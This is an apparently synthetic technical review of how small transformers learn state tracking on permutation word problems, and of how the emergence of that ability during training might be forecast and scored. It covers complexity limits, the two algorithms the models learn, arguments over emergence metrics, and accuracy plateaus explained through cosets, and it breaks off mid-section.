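# Forecasting when small language models learn to track state

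## What state tracking is, and what a forecast of its appearance must say

State tracking is the ability to work out the current state of a system from its starting state and a sequence of updates. Someone who follows the pea in a shell game is tracking state. Language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, need this ability to follow a story, work out what a program prints, or know where the pieces stand in a chess game. It can appear suddenly during training, after a long period in which the model seems to make no progress. Researchers don't yet know whether they can forecast that moment from measurements made earlier in the same training run. They have scored such forecasts for other capabilities, chiefly induction heads (attention circuits that continue a repeated passage by copying what followed it before) and grokking (a late jump from memorising the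 training examples to solving new ones). No published study appears to have scored them, run by run, for state tracking.

### The permutation word problem

Put five objects, A to E, in positions 1 to 5, and swap the contents of two positions at a time.

| Update | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| swap positions 1 and 4 | D B C A E |
| swap positions 4 and 5 | D B C E A |
| swap positions 2 and 5 | D A C E B |
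| swap positions 1 and 2 | A D C E B |

Object A moves through positions 4, 5 and 2, then returns to position 1. Anyone who misses the swap of positions 4 and 5 gets E D C A B instead, with A in position 4. The order of the swaps also matters, since the same four in reverse give A E C B D.

Each swap is a permutation, or rearrangement, of the objects. Applying one permutation after another gives another permutation, and the set of all permutations of *n* objects, with this way of combining them, is the symmetric group S<sub>n</sub>. S<sub>5</sub> has 120 elements. The *word problem* on a group is to compute the product of a sequence of its elements. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write a<sub>0</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>t</sub> for the updates and s<sub>t</sub> = a<sub>0</sub>a<sub>1</sub>⋯a<sub>t</sub> for the state. Their models receive the updates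 and must output the state after each one.

A light switch gives a simple example of state tracking. If 0 means "do nothing" and 1 means "flip", the sequence 0011 leaves the light as it was. Tracking whether the light is on is the parity problem, which is equivalent to the word problem on S<sub>2</sub>. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) calls it the simplest state-tracking task. The word problem on S<sub>5</sub> is one of the hard cases, and it can be part of tasks that look unrelated to it. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) translates every permutation of five objects into a series of chess moves that permutes five pieces in the same way, so a system that can follow all such games could also solve the word problem on S<sub>5</sub>. The translation works when each move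 names only the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the tracking easier.

*Depth* is the number of updates a model must compose to answer correctly, which is four in the table above. This usage follows *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025), which tested models on swaps described in plain English. GPT-3.5 correctly placed one person to the left or right of another 95% of the time when nobody had moved, but only 48% of the time after two swaps, no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 90% when nobody had moved and 100% after two swaps. The older model therefore failed at applying updates, since it answered well at depth 0. Many papers also use "depth" for the number of layers in a network, but below it always means the number of updates.

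### Why depth is hard for transformers

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Tokens are typically words or pieces of words, but in these experiments each permutation is one token. In each layer, an attention mechanism lets every position gather information from earlier positions, and a small feedforward network then processes each position separately. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, so a six-layer model has six rounds of computation, whether the input contains four swaps or four hundred.

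Complexity theory makes this limit precise. The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits of reasonable size can solve with a constant number of layers, however long the input. These circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 when at least *k* of their inputs are 1. In the class NC<sup>1</sup>, the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the word problem on S<sub>5</sub> is complete for NC<sup>1</sup>, which means that it belongs to the class and that a much simpler computation can translate every other problem in the class into it. So if a transformer with a fixed number of layers could track five objects at every depth, TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> would be the same class.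 Most complexity theorists doubt that they are, but nobody has proved that they differ, so the limit on transformers depends on that assumption.

The difficulty begins with five objects. The permutations of four or fewer objects form solvable groups, which can roughly be built from simple counters. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that a constant number of layers suffices for every solvable system. The smallest group outside this theorem is A<sub>5</sub>, the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Experimenters often use it in place of S<sub>5</sub>.

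A transformer can use fewer layers than there are updates because permutations combine associatively, so a<sub>0</sub>a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub>a<sub>3</sub> equals (a<sub>0</sub>a<sub>1</sub>)(a<sub>2</sub>a<sub>3</sub>). A network can merge the first pair of swaps in the table into one permutation while merging the other pair, then merge the two results. This takes two rounds for four updates and ten for 1,024. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can do this for any system with finitely many states, with a number of layers that grows as the logarithm of the sequence length. Their construction needed different weights for each length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed that requirement by looping a block of layers. They also showed that 4⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ + 5 layers are enough if each length *n* can have its own transformer, which comes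 to 29 layers for 64 updates and 33 for 128.

These are statements about what weights could exist, and training might not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million A<sub>5</sub> sequences and recorded the last position at which each model still reached 95% accuracy. (A stricter version of this measure is the *exact frontier*, the longest unbroken prefix of a sequence over which a model's state predictions stay above a set accuracy.) The results fell near the line

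layers = 4.8 log<sub>2</sub> *n* − 15.8,

with r² = 0.93. On that line six layers reach about 23 updates and 24 layers about 313. Adding width, the size of the vector that the model keeps at each position, helped far less: in six-layer models each doubling bought about seven more updates. The agreement with theory is close, but each point on the line is the best of several runs that differed only in their random start. The line therefore describes roughly how far a model of a given size can get, and leaves open how many runs get there and after how much training.

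Recurrent neural networks do not have this problem. They read one token at a time and carry a vector, the hidden state, from each token to the next, so the amount of consecutive computation grows with the input. One layer is enough because the hidden state can store the current arrangement and change with each new swap. Training is slow, however, because the network cannot process token 500 until it has finished token 499. Merrill and colleagues compared the architectures on three groups of 60 elements each and found that one-layer recurrent networks learned all three at every length tested. Transformers needed more layers for longer sequences in A<sub>5</sub>, and also in A<sub>4</sub> × Z<sub>5</sub>, a solvable group for which a circuit with a constant number of layers exists. Either transformers cannot express that solution or it is hard to find through training, and the experiment could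 not distinguish between these explanations.

Some recurrent models lack this advantage. The state-space models S4 and Mamba update their state by linear operations simple enough to run in parallel, and they needed extra layers just as transformers did. Part of Mamba's problem is that every update multiplies the state by a number between 0 and 1, so the state cannot flip back and forth as it must to track parity. When Grazzi and colleagues let the multiplier go down to −1, the models learned parity.

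Transformers can also track state by writing down each intermediate state and reading it back. Rezaee and colleagues found that this helped most of the models they tested. The forecasting problem concerns tracking inside the network in a single pass, where an observer can't see the intermediate states without tools for inspecting the network.

### Emergence within a run and across sizes

A training run is a series of *training steps*. At each step the program runs the model on a batch of examples, computes the *loss*, which measures how badly the model did, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. For language models the loss is usually cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The program periodically saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the current weights that researchers can examine later. The *seed* is the random number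 that fixes the initial weights and usually the order of the data. The *configuration* is everything else the experimenter fixes beforehand (architecture, data, batch size, context length, learning rate).

Researchers often study a checkpoint with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read some quantity from the model's internal activations. Li and colleagues train one probe per layer to recover the current permutation and test it on held-out sequences. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, Li and colleagues overwrite activations and check whether the output changes.

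Emergence within a training run means that a capability is absent at one step and present at a later one. In the better-known sense, used in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), an ability is emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is ...". Each point on that paper's graphs is a separate model, and the horizontal axis is the amount of computation or the number of parameters. For example, GPT-3 models had close to zero accuracy on three-digit arithmetic until the 13-billion-parameter version, where accuracy jumped.

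State tracking can emerge both as models get larger and during training, for different reasons. If a task needs a minimum number of layers, only models large enough to have them can learn it. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) offers this as an explanation of emergence across sizes, using a retrieval task. Composing permutations fits the same pattern. But this doesn't explain when during training a model learns the task. Two runs of the same 12-layer model have the same capacity, yet one may learn the task long before the other, or be the only one to learn it.

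Liu and colleagues found early evidence that seeds matter. Their transformers reached over 99% accuracy on S<sub>5</sub> sequences of length 100 in the best of 20 runs. Ten S<sub>5</sub> training curves differed widely, and in some of their experiments accuracy fell as training continued. Learning times can also vary within a single run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that in Pythia 410M, an openly published language model, the probability of the correct token in a copying task rose sharply at different training steps for different examples. The time at which a model learned a task is therefore defined only once someone fixes a set of test examples and a pass mark.

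### What a smoother metric settles

The need for a pass mark leads to a dispute over whether the jumps are real. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the sudden abilities listed by Wei and colleagues result from the way the models were scored. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they argued that a model's probability of reasoning correctly may rise smoothly while an all-or-nothing score stays at its minimum and then jumps, and they found that most of the curves became smooth when replotted with a continuous measure. They accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

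*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a hidden score that grows gradually with scale *s*, z = a log *s* + b, and a benchmark that reports 1 when z exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the benchmark result jumps even though the score grows smoothly. State tracking adds a second cause of such jumps, because errors compound. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model applies each update correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets a sequence of 20 updates entirely right with probability *p*<sup>20</sup>, which rises from 12% to 82% as *p* rises from 0.90 to 0.99.

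Wei and colleagues conceded part of this a year earlier. They noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains, and found that on six tasks the cross-entropy loss was already improving in small models whose accuracy was near chance. They also noted that some of the jumps they reported were on multiple-choice questions, where partial credit is not an issue. They could not use the cross-entropy curves to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise.

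Others have replied that some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is the most relevant here because it used intermediate checkpoints to follow models through training. On two collections of exam questions, it replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct choice and with the Brier score, a squared error on the predicted probabilities. Both measures still began to improve only once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks that stay discontinuous after the metric changes, including translation from French to English. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

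The outcome matters less for forecasting than one might expect. If a smooth metric rises before the jump, it shows that the model was improving while the headline score stayed flat, so the metric is worth logging. If errors compounded independently, accuracy at depth 5 would be enough to predict accuracy at depth 20, since *p*<sup>20</sup> is the fourth power of *p*<sup>5</sup>. But that formula need not hold for transformers that merge updates in pairs, and an observer can't date the jump from a rising curve without knowing the curve's shape. The threshold isn't arbitrary even if the underlying improvement is smooth. Someone who needs the exact state after 20 updates can use a system with 82% or 99% accuracy but not one with 12%, and can reasonably ask when the change will come.

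### The parts of a forecast

Noticing a rise in a plot after the fact does not count as a forecast. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint on induction heads and grokking, Howe (2026) criticizes earlier work for offering warning signs without scoring them, and sets out what scoring requires. These requirements apply to state tracking with little change.

The *event* is the first training step at which the model passes a fixed test of behaviour, and that step is the run's *emergence time*. For state tracking, the test must specify a depth. For example, it could require the correct final arrangement on 95% of unseen sequences of 16 swaps at two consecutive evaluations. Requiring two passes guards against flukes, which are a real danger when curves are as unstable as those for S<sub>5</sub>. The pass mark must also be absolute. Howe first used half of each run's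 own maximum score, but dropped that rule after it failed twice, once because of an outlier late in training. A worse problem for live use is that a run's maximum isn't known until the run ends.

The forecaster reads the log up to the present step and may raise one *alarm*. The *lead time* is the number of steps from the alarm to the event. If the alarm comes at step 8,000 and the model passes the test at step 10,000, the lead time is 2,000 steps. An alarm after the event gets no credit, and a run that reaches the event without an alarm is a miss. A signal that fires as the capability arrives is a *nowcast*. Nowcasts can order the runs almost perfectly from earliest to latest while giving little warning. A training-loss rule in Howe's experiments did this with a median lead time of 50 steps. A correlation between alarm times and event times therefore means little unless the lead time is reported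 with it.

A forecaster that always raises an alarm never misses, so a test also needs *negative runs*, in which the capability does not appear. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of these runs in which the forecaster raises an alarm. In a *censored run*, training ended before the capability appeared, so we know only that the emergence time is later than the last step. An alarm in such a run may have been right. Howe counts censored runs as one kind of negative but grants that alarms in them can be legitimate, and gives more weight to runs built so that the capability cannot form, for example by removing the training signal it needs or by using too few layers. The complexity results suggest how to build such runs for state tracking. By the line that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted, a six-layer model should be unable to track state at depth 200.

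Finally, a forecast of when state tracking will appear should be an interval with a stated coverage, such as "between steps 9,500 and 11,000, with 90% confidence." New runs can refute such forecasts, since about nine in ten of these intervals should contain the event. The width matters as much as the coverage, because an interval that spans the whole run is always right but useless.

A forecast can address whether a model will learn to track state, when it will do so, or which mechanism it will use, and evidence on one of these questions is often weak evidence on the others. *Whether* the capability will appear depends partly on the configuration, and the number of layers may settle it before training starts. *When* it will appear applies only to runs that succeed. Within one configuration, there is something to predict only to the extent that seeds differ, because a constant would be a perfect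 forecast if every seed succeeded at the same step. *Which mechanism* the model will use is a separate question because two models can pass the same test and behave differently outside it. Liu and colleagues found evidence that transformers trained on parity counted the 1s in the sequence and then checked whether the total was even. Those models were accurate on familiar inputs but failed when the count was one they had rarely seen. Li and colleagues found that models trained on permutations settle on one of two algorithms, that the choice varies from run to run, and that it sometimes determines how well a model handles long sequences.

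## Permutation tracking in transformers: two learned algorithms and their loss curves

Transformers learn one of two algorithms for composing permutations, and accuracy rises differently during training depending on which one they learn. With one algorithm, accuracy on a simple property of the state rises before accuracy on the state itself, while with the other, the two rise together. Logging that property would therefore give an early sign of state tracking in only some runs.

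### Models, data and training

Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 permutations for S<sub>3</sub>, which has six elements, and did the same for S<sub>5</sub>. They trained on 90% of the sequences and kept the rest for analysis. Most experiments start from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model that had already learned to predict ordinary text. Others use different sizes of Pythia or GPT-2, an older OpenAI model family, and some start from random weights.

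The loss adds up over all the states in a sequence:

loss = −Σ<sub>t=0…99</sub> log *p*(s<sub>t</sub> | a<sub>0</sub>, …, a<sub>t</sub>)

Each sequence therefore contains a hundred problems, from depth 1 to depth 100. The first is trivial, because s<sub>0</sub> is a<sub>0</sub>. Each run went through the data 20 times in batches of 128 sequences, or about 140,000 training steps.

### Four candidate algorithms

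Before looking inside the models, Li and colleagues listed four algorithms that a transformer might use.

The *sequential* algorithm applies one update per layer, so s<sub>1</sub> is ready after layer 1, s<sub>2</sub> after layer 2, and so on. A 12-layer model could finish only 13 of the 100 states this way, so high accuracy at depth 100 rules this algorithm out.

The *parallel* algorithm uses a fixed number of layers at any depth. The complexity results in the previous section make this very unlikely for S<sub>5</sub>, but it would work for S<sub>3</sub>. The permutations of three objects correspond to the flips and turns of a triangle. To find the final orientation, a network can count the flips modulo 2 and the turns modulo 3, reversing the direction of each turn that comes after an odd number of flips.

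The *associative* algorithm is the pairwise merging described in the previous section. After layer *l*, each position in the sequence holds the product of the last 2<sup>*l*</sup> updates, or of all of them if there have been fewer. This is how it handles eight updates, a<sub>0</sub> to a<sub>7</sub>:

| Layer | Position 1 holds | Position 3 holds | Position 7 holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (input) | a<sub>1</sub> | a<sub>3</sub> | a<sub>7</sub> |
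| 1 | a<sub>0</sub>a<sub>1</sub> = s<sub>1</sub> | a<sub>2</sub>a<sub>3</sub> | a<sub>6</sub>a<sub>7</sub> |
| 2 | s<sub>1</sub> | a<sub>0</sub>a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub>a<sub>3</sub> = s<sub>3</sub> | a<sub>4</sub>a<sub>5</sub>a<sub>6</sub>a<sub>7</sub> |
| 3 | s<sub>1</sub> | s<sub>3</sub> | a<sub>0</sub>a<sub>1</sub>⋯a<sub>7</sub> = s<sub>7</sub> |

Position 7 reads a<sub>6</sub> from position 6 in layer 1, then a<sub>4</sub>a<sub>5</sub> from position 5 in layer 2, then a<sub>0</sub>a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub>a<sub>3</sub> from position 3 in layer 3. Each layer doubles the number of updates position 7 covers, from one to two, four and eight. Until the merge in layer 3, position 7 records only how the objects move between two moments, not the state. At this rate seven layers cover 128 updates, so a 12-layer model has more than enough layers for 100 updates.

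The *parity-associative* algorithm adds a shortcut. A permutation's *parity* is even or odd, depending on whether producing it takes an even or odd number of swaps. The parity of a whole sequence is the sum of the parities of its updates, modulo 2. The order of the updates doesn't matter, so a network can find the parity by counting the odd updates, which takes a fixed number of layers. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible states. In the previous section's example of four swaps, the correct arrangement A D C E B is even, while E D C A B, the result of missing one swap, is odd. Parity alone would expose that mistake, but it would not identify which of the 60 even arrangements was right. The model works out the rest of the state, which Li and colleagues call the parity complement, by merging spans as before.

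### What probes and patches should show

Li and colleagues trained a *state probe* to predict the current permutation and a *parity probe* to predict only whether that permutation is even or odd. What the two probes can recover from each layer should depend on which algorithm the model learned.

To check which information the model uses, they did *prefix patching*. They took two sequences that differ only in the first update and ran the model on the second. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activations from the start of the sequence up to some position with those from the first sequence. They then measured how far the model's answer moved toward its answer for the first sequence, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete restoration). The key result is how long a prefix they had to replace. In the example with eight updates, the information about a<sub>0</sub> needed at position 7 is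 in position 0 at the input, position 1 after layer 1, position 3 after layer 2 and position 7 after layer 3. The required prefix length therefore grows from 1 to 2, 4 and 8.

| Algorithm | States the state probe can read | Parity probe | Prefix to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | one more per layer | rises with the state probe, or stays at chance | one position longer per layer |
| Parallel | all, after a fixed number of layers | perfect after a fixed number of layers | the whole sequence, after a fixed number of layers |
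| Associative | twice as many per layer | rises with the state probe, or stays at chance | twice as long per layer |
| Parity-associative | twice as many per layer | perfect after the first few layers | depends on the pair of sequences |

For the parity-associative algorithm, the result depends on whether the two final states have the same parity. If they do, only the complement has to change, and the required prefix doubles in length at each layer, as it does for the associative algorithm. If they don't, the final position already holds the wrong parity after the early layers, so replacing earlier positions can restore the complement but not the parity of the answer.

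### Which algorithms the models learned

On both S<sub>3</sub> and S<sub>5</sub>, the trained models fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative algorithm. No model behaved as the sequential or parallel algorithm predicts, even though the parallel one can solve S<sub>3</sub>. Patching the parity-associative models produced answers of the wrong parity, as expected. The two methods also agreed on each model's group. Li and colleagues caution that matching an algorithm's signature is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model implements it, so the actual computation may be more complicated than the pseudocode.

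The attention patterns support the same conclusion. Each layer contains several parallel attention mechanisms, called *heads*. In the early layers of parity-associative models, some heads attend mostly to the odd updates, which a network has to count. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd updates than to even ones. The best head scored 90% in a parity-associative model on S<sub>3</sub> and 84% in one on S<sub>5</sub>. No head in the associative models scored above 6%.

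After finding the parity, the parity-associative models behave less regularly. On S<sub>3</sub>, the complement has three values, each covering one even and one odd state, but different runs paired the states differently. In a model trained on S<sub>5</sub>, three-dimensional plots of the internal representations showed four clusters that depended mainly on where the first object ended up, and many different states overlapped. Li and colleagues suspect that these models partly rely on heuristics or memorized cases at this stage.

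This could explain why parity-associative models generally do worse on long sequences. Models of both kinds were accurate up to roughly the length they had trained on, then got worse abruptly. For each model, Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%, once for the state and once for its parity. The two lengths were equal in associative models, but in parity-associative models the parity stayed accurate for longer than the state. In one run of a poorly trained model from *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), accuracy fell below 98% at position 9 for the state and at position 91 for parity.

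### What decides between them

The algorithm a model learns varies between runs that differ only in the order of the training data. These runs can start from identical pretrained weights, so no one could always predict the algorithm from the initial weights alone. Li and colleagues tried up to 12 data orders and found that the odds depend strongly on the configuration. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, with or without pretraining. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm when pretrained and the parity-associative one when trained from random weights. Model size made little difference.

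These tendencies may not hold when the task is worded differently. Li and colleagues also trained Pythia-160M on S<sub>3</sub> problems written in English, such as "swap positions 2 and 3". The pretrained model showed signs of the parity-associative algorithm, while the one that started from random weights looked more like the associative algorithm. This reverses the pattern seen with symbols, although the comparison rests on a single example of each.

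Training on a different task first could settle the choice. Li and colleagues ran these experiments on S<sub>3</sub>:

- *Parity first.* Models that first learned to output only the parity of a sequence went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm. This also worked on pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise leaned the other way.
- *Parity inside the network.* An extra loss term that made an early layer encode parity had the same effect.
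- *Topics first.* Some models first learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents, in which the six permutations played the part of words and each document mixed a few "topics" with different word frequencies. When these models started from random weights, they always learned the associative algorithm. A second set of topics gave the same result.
- *Random symbols first.* Documents without any such structure left the odds unchanged, so extra training alone does not explain the effect of the topics.

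In a fifth attempt, which failed, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 updates, then 25, 50 and 100, because they guessed that parity would be less useful on short sequences. Two models learned the associative algorithm and three the parity-associative one, about the same split as before. At 25 updates, all five were perfect on both state and parity. At the next stage, only the associative models could extend what they had learned from 25 updates to 50. A log restricted to lengths the model had already mastered would therefore not have shown the difference.

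MIT's news article about the work, *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), quotes Belinda Li as saying that models that use a heuristic early in training "start to build these tricks into their mechanisms". The experiments that taught parity first support this, because the experimenters introduced the heuristic. Ordinary runs provide weaker evidence, since the same factor might cause a run to find parity early and make its later computation brittle. The article suggests that larger models such as GPT-4.1 would give similar results because size mattered little, but this extrapolates from small models and synthetic data.

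### What moves first during training

Li and colleagues examined the training of two Pythia models on S<sub>5</sub>, one of each type. Both learned to handle longer and longer sequences, so accuracy rose at early positions before it rose at later ones.

The associative model improved on parity and state together. The parity-associative model first learned the parity of the state across all 100 positions, then the states themselves. Associative models also tended to converge faster and reach a lower final loss.

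On S<sub>5</sub>, learning parity is easier to see in the loss than in the accuracy. A model that guesses evenly among the group's 120 elements has a loss of ln 120 ≈ 4.79 per position. If it always gets the parity right and guesses evenly among the remaining 60, the loss falls to ln 60 ≈ 4.09, a drop of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, or about 14%. Accuracy on the state rises only from 0.8% to 1.7%, which would be almost invisible on a graph running from 0 to 100%. On S<sub>3</sub>, the same drop takes the loss from 1.79 to 1.10, and accuracy rises from 17% to 33%.

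Models that have learned different things can still have the same average loss. Suppose a model is exact on the first *k* of 100 positions and guesses on the rest. Its average loss is (1 − *k*/100) × 4.79 if it has not learned parity and (1 − *k*/100) × 4.09 if it has. An average of 3.68 could come from a model that tracks ten updates and gets only the parity right after that, or from one that tracks 23 and has not learned parity. Logging the loss at each position would distinguish them, though in real models accuracy can fall gradually around position *k*.

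In both kinds of run, an observer can extrapolate the advance from early positions to later ones, because *k* is in effect the exact frontier. But the advance may stop, so a frontier that moves from 5 to 10 to 15 updates might never reach 30. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, most with four layers, on word problems of finite groups. When the models could not write out intermediate states, the length of the prefix they could track levelled off at a value set by the number of layers.

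The timing of changes in the internal signals is less clear. Li and colleagues report probe results, patching results and attention scores for trained models, but do not plot them against training steps. They sorted later runs by behaviour after 10,000 steps "rather than waiting for the full probing and patching signatures to emerge", which suggests that the complete internal signature appears after the difference in behaviour. A partial signature could still appear earlier. The parity heads are an obvious candidate because the model needs something like them before it can count odd updates, and scoring them requires only the attention weights and a batch of test sequences.

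### Predicting the algorithm and predicting the time

Li and colleagues write in their abstract that the emergence of these mechanisms ["can be predicted and controlled"]. The experiments on S<sub>3</sub> support the claim of control, but only over which algorithm a model learns. The prediction is also about the choice of algorithm, not the step at which a model will be able to track a given number of updates. Li and colleagues don't define such an event or measure lead time.

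Even for the choice of algorithm, it's not obvious how far in advance the prediction is made. The test is applied at 10,000 steps, only about 7% of a full run. But it compares the sequence lengths at which accuracy on state and on parity falls below 98%, so it needs a model that is already accurate on some sequences. By then the model has learned shallow state tracking, and only deeper tracking is left to predict. The paper also doesn't report how often the label assigned at 10,000 steps matched the results of probing and patching at the end of the same run, which is needed to score the prediction.

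Knowing which algorithm a model is learning might still help predict when state tracking will emerge, because associative models tend to converge faster. A forecaster could start with a wide interval and shift it earlier or later once the algorithm became clear. This would require emergence times from many runs of each type within one configuration. Comparing across configurations would be risky because pretrained Pythia models tend to learn the associative algorithm, and pretraining could speed up learning for other reasons. GPT-2 would be better for measuring the difference in emergence times, since its runs split about evenly between the two algorithms.

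A more basic problem with an alarm based on parity is that parity is a precursor only in parity-associative runs, where the model learns it first and builds its answer from it. In associative runs, parity accuracy rises along with state accuracy, so an alarm that waits for parity to rise first would never go off, and these tend to be the runs that learn soonest. False alarms are also likely, because a four-layer model might learn parity over all 100 positions, which takes no extra layers, but never get the state right beyond the first dozen or two.

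## Partial solutions: plateaus before exact tracking, or in place of it

Parity is one of many partial solutions to the word problem. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhiyu Zhang and Yupeng Li use group theory to determine which partial solutions a model can keep up to date and how accurate each one makes it. Accuracy often plateaus at one of these levels during training. Some runs later reach exact tracking and others don't, and this can happen even when they plateau at the same level.

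### Cosets, quotients and the abelianization

In the earlier example of four swaps on the objects A to E, someone who watches only A can track it without knowing where the other objects are, but can't tell which of the 24 possible orders those four are in.

The 24 permutations that leave A in place form a *subgroup*, meaning that combining any two of them, or undoing one, gives another permutation in the set. All the states with A in a given position form a *coset* of that subgroup, so there are five cosets of 24 states each. In general, a subgroup H divides the group into cosets of |H| states each. Zhang and Li prove that a system that reads updates one at a time can keep a division of the states up to date exactly when its parts are the right cosets of some subgroup.

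Merging spans of updates in pairs is more demanding. Suppose one part of a network records that the first ten updates move an object from position 1 to position 4, and another part records where the next ten would move an object that starts at position 1. These records can't be combined, because the object is at position 4 when the second span begins. Parities can be combined, since two odd spans always make an even one. A subgroup whose cosets combine in this way is *normal*, and its cosets form a smaller group, the *quotient*. Besides S<sub>5</sub> itself and the subgroup containing only the identity, the only normal subgroup of S<sub>5</sub> is A<sub>5</sub>, whose two cosets are the even and the odd permutations.

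A<sub>4</sub>, the group of 12 even permutations of four objects, has a less familiar quotient. There are three ways to split four positions into two pairs: 12|34, 13|24 and 14|23. Each permutation in A<sub>4</sub> moves these three pairings around a cycle by zero, one or two steps. The identity and the three double swaps, such as swapping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, move them zero steps. These four permutations form a normal subgroup called V<sub>4</sub>. The 12 states therefore fall into three classes of four, and a model can find the right class by adding up the steps modulo 3.

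The order of the updates doesn't affect that sum. The finest quotient with this property is the *abelianization*, and *f* is the number of states in each of its classes. For A<sub>4</sub>, *f* is 4. For S<sub>4</sub>, the abelianization records only parity, so *f* is 12. S<sub>4</sub> also has a finer quotient with six classes of four states, one for each arrangement of the three pairings. Finding the right class in that quotient requires knowing the order of the updates.

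### Why accuracy stops at 1/*f*

If a model always identifies the right class but has nothing to distinguish its *f* equally likely members, its answer is correct with probability 1/*f*. If it sometimes gets the class wrong, then

exact accuracy ≈ class accuracy / *f*.

This formula has no parameters to fit. Zhang and Li tested it on four-layer transformers with about 3.2 million parameters, which they trained from random weights on sequences of 100 updates drawn uniformly from the whole group. The standard run had 74,219 steps with 256 sequences each. They averaged accuracy over positions 17 to 100 to leave out the early positions that these models can track exactly. One A<sub>4</sub> model identified the right class 99.96% of the time. The formula therefore predicts an exact accuracy of 24.99%, and they measured 24.98%.

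| Group | States | *f* | Predicted accuracy within the right class | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D<sub>4</sub> (symmetries of a square) | 8 | 2 | 50% | 49.95–50.05% |
| S<sub>3</sub> | 6 | 3 | 33.33% | 33.32–33.39% |
| A<sub>4</sub> | 12 | 4 | 25% | 25.00–25.02% |
| SL(2,3) (a group of 2×2 matrices) | 24 | 8 | 12.5% | 12.45–12.49% |
| S<sub>4</sub> | 24 | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% |
| S<sub>5</sub> | 120 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% |

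The ranges cover two seeds for D<sub>4</sub> and three for each of the others. The runs for D<sub>4</sub>, A<sub>4</sub> and SL(2,3) were twice as long as the standard run, partly because some models had not finished learning the class. A<sub>4</sub> and SL(2,3) both have three classes, so the difference between 25% and 12.5% reflects the size of the classes, not their number. Two control groups also behaved as expected. For a counter modulo 8, where order never matters and *f* is 1, the models tracked the full state with about 99% accuracy. For A<sub>5</sub>, whose only class contains all 60 states, the models stayed at chance.

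The A<sub>4</sub> model gave the four members of the class nearly equal probabilities. Zhang and Li measured how far each prediction was from an even split, and the average distance was 0.0002 bits, where certainty about one member would give 2 bits. The model's 25% accuracy therefore didn't come from confidently picking one member and being right a quarter of the time.

### What a model can know without the order of the updates

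A model is *order-blind* if its output depends only on how many times each update occurs. Zhang and Li prove that, for sequences of three or more updates, an order-blind model can always determine the abelianization class but nothing finer. Their proof pairs sequences that contain the same updates in different orders and lead to different states. An order-blind model must give both the same answer. Chains of such pairs connect all the states in a class, so the model can't reliably tell any two of them apart.

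A second theorem limits how accurately an order-blind model can guess the state. If the updates are random and evenly distributed over a finite group, the model's best possible accuracy never rises as sequences get longer, and it approaches 1/*f*. On A<sub>4</sub>, the best accuracy is 50% after three updates, 41% after four, 27% after eight and about 25.02% after 17. Counts help on short sequences because some collections of updates lead to one state more often than to others, but they soon stop helping.

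To see whether trained transformers behave this way, Zhang and Li shuffled the updates before each position and compared the predictions. In 28 models on seven groups, shuffling changed the predictions beyond the exact frontier by only 0.001 to 0.016 bits on average. This suggests that the models compose the first few updates exactly and then fall back on counting, though it does not prove that they ignore order completely beyond the frontier. Counting takes no more layers at depth 100 than at depth 20, so a score of 1/*f* at great depth is not evidence that a model can compose many updates.

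Some plateaus are higher than 1/*f*. One transformer that Zhang and Li trained only on the odd permutations of S<sub>4</sub> learned the finer quotient, which has six classes, and its accuracy within the right class was 25%. It identified the right class almost perfectly up to position 20, but only 72% of the time at position 100.

### Transformers that stayed on the plateau

The exact frontier shows whether a transformer on a plateau is still making progress. Zhang and Li chose the frontier's 75% accuracy threshold after looking at 14 runs, then kept it fixed.

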